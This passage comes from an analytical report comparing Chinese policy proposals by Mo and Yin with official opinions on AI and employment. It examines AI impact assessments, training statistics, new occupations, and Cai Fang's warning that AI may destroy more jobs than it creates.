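| Pay | Minimum wages, collective wage bargaining, higher pay for skills (October) | Adapt income distribution to AI | Same concern; only Mo names instruments |
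| Unemployment risk | Monitor job losses and prepare for large-scale unemployment (October) | Monitoring, early warning, research and a response system | Agreement |

The third row matters most in practice. A company can replace its customer service staff with software without a public project, so it might never come under the reviews that Mo and Yin want. An assessment of AI applications could affect that company, depending on which applications the government includes and whether a poor result has any consequences, but the summary doesn't specify either.

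Mo is the more specific of the two about pay. He argues that higher minimum wages and wider wage bargaining would give workers a share of the gains but, as in 2013, does not discuss how employers might respond, in this case by replacing more workers.

No influence is documented behind these similarities, and there are good reasons not to assume it. China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* traces the assessment idea to a party plenum in October 2025, which called for better employment assessments in response to new technology. The ministry announced in January 2026 that it would issue documents on AI and jobs. In March, Ma Yide, a deputy to the national legislature, proposed assessments specifically for AI, and this proposal is closer to the final wording than anything Mo had published. The labor minister, Wang Xiaoping, said the same month that measures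 were under study, as Cheng (2026) reports in *China to leverage AI in push to boost job creation, upgrade*.

The opinions take the phrase "employment-friendly development" in their title from Xi's 2024 speech, and Mo and Yin use it too. There is no evidence that Xi got the idea from Mo before it reached the State Council, although Mo spoke just before him that day. Mo works for a ministry that was preparing policy on this subject, and his October article may partly reflect drafts already circulating.

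### Will training and new occupations make up for the losses?

Mo and Yin attribute the mismatch fundamentally to workers' skills, so much of their argument is about training. They report that China provided more than 92 million subsidized training places between 2021 and 2025, and that workers obtained over 44 million skill certificates. They also cite company pay surveys in which workers with higher skill grades earn more.

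These figures show that the government can organize training on an enormous scale, but not that the training gets displaced people back into work. The first figure counts enrollments, so one person can appear several times. The pay surveys compare workers who may have differed in ability and experience before they took any course. Mo and Yin also don't report how many trainees had lost a job to automation, or what they earned afterwards.

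Results from individual programs are mixed. *推动高质量充分就业取得新进展* (Qiu Chaoyi et al., 2026) describes courses in Yongzhou, Hunan, for jobs such as AI trainer and drone pilot. The city provided 11,000 training places in the first half of 2026, and just over 5,000 trainees had found work. Some of the others may have finished only recently, and some of the 5,000 would have found jobs anyway. The paper also reports the national plan for 2026–30, which is to provide more than 50 million subsidized places. The final number may be higher, but this minimum is well below the number provided in the previous five years, even though Mo expects more people to need retraining.

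Mo argues, without giving data on new occupations, that higher productivity will raise output and create new industries, and that history shows technical progress need not reduce employment. Li Junqiang (2026), in *人工智能蓬勃发展，会提供哪些就业机会*, reports that the labor ministry has recognized 110 new occupations since 2019, more than 30 of them closely related to AI. Li also cites a World Economic Forum forecast that AI and other causes will eliminate 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create 170 million.

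A list of occupations shows little about how many people work in them, since an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with a million. Official recognition mainly helps with training standards and certificates. The World Economic Forum's forecast is about numbers of jobs, but it combines AI with other trends and covers the whole world, so it can't show whether AI will create more jobs in China than it removes.

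The most serious published doubt comes from Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who warns in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025) that AI may create fewer jobs than it destroys, and create them later. Mo concedes that there is a delay, and his remark that gains and losses differ in scale is consistent with a shortfall in jobs. But his policies work best if the delay is the main problem, because training can help people move from old jobs to new ones but can't make up for a lack of jobs. Mo's point that AI now threatens both mental and manual work also makes it harder to say what people should train for.

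Cai would intervene earlier, through laws and policies that steer developers away from building AI to replace workers. He argues that productivity can rise without cutting labor, and that innovation has purposes besides productivity. Zhu Yanran (2026) reports in *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* that Wang Ruomeng of the state planning commission said on 3 November that AI projects would give priority to dangerous, dirty and exhausting work such as mining and work at heights. This fits Mo's hope that AI will make bad jobs safer, but it does little for the young office workers he expects to suffer first.

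In an interview with the reporter He Xin (2026), *“有活没人干、有人没活干”不能都怪AI*, Cai said that AI was not the largest source of disruption to employment and could raise productivity across society.
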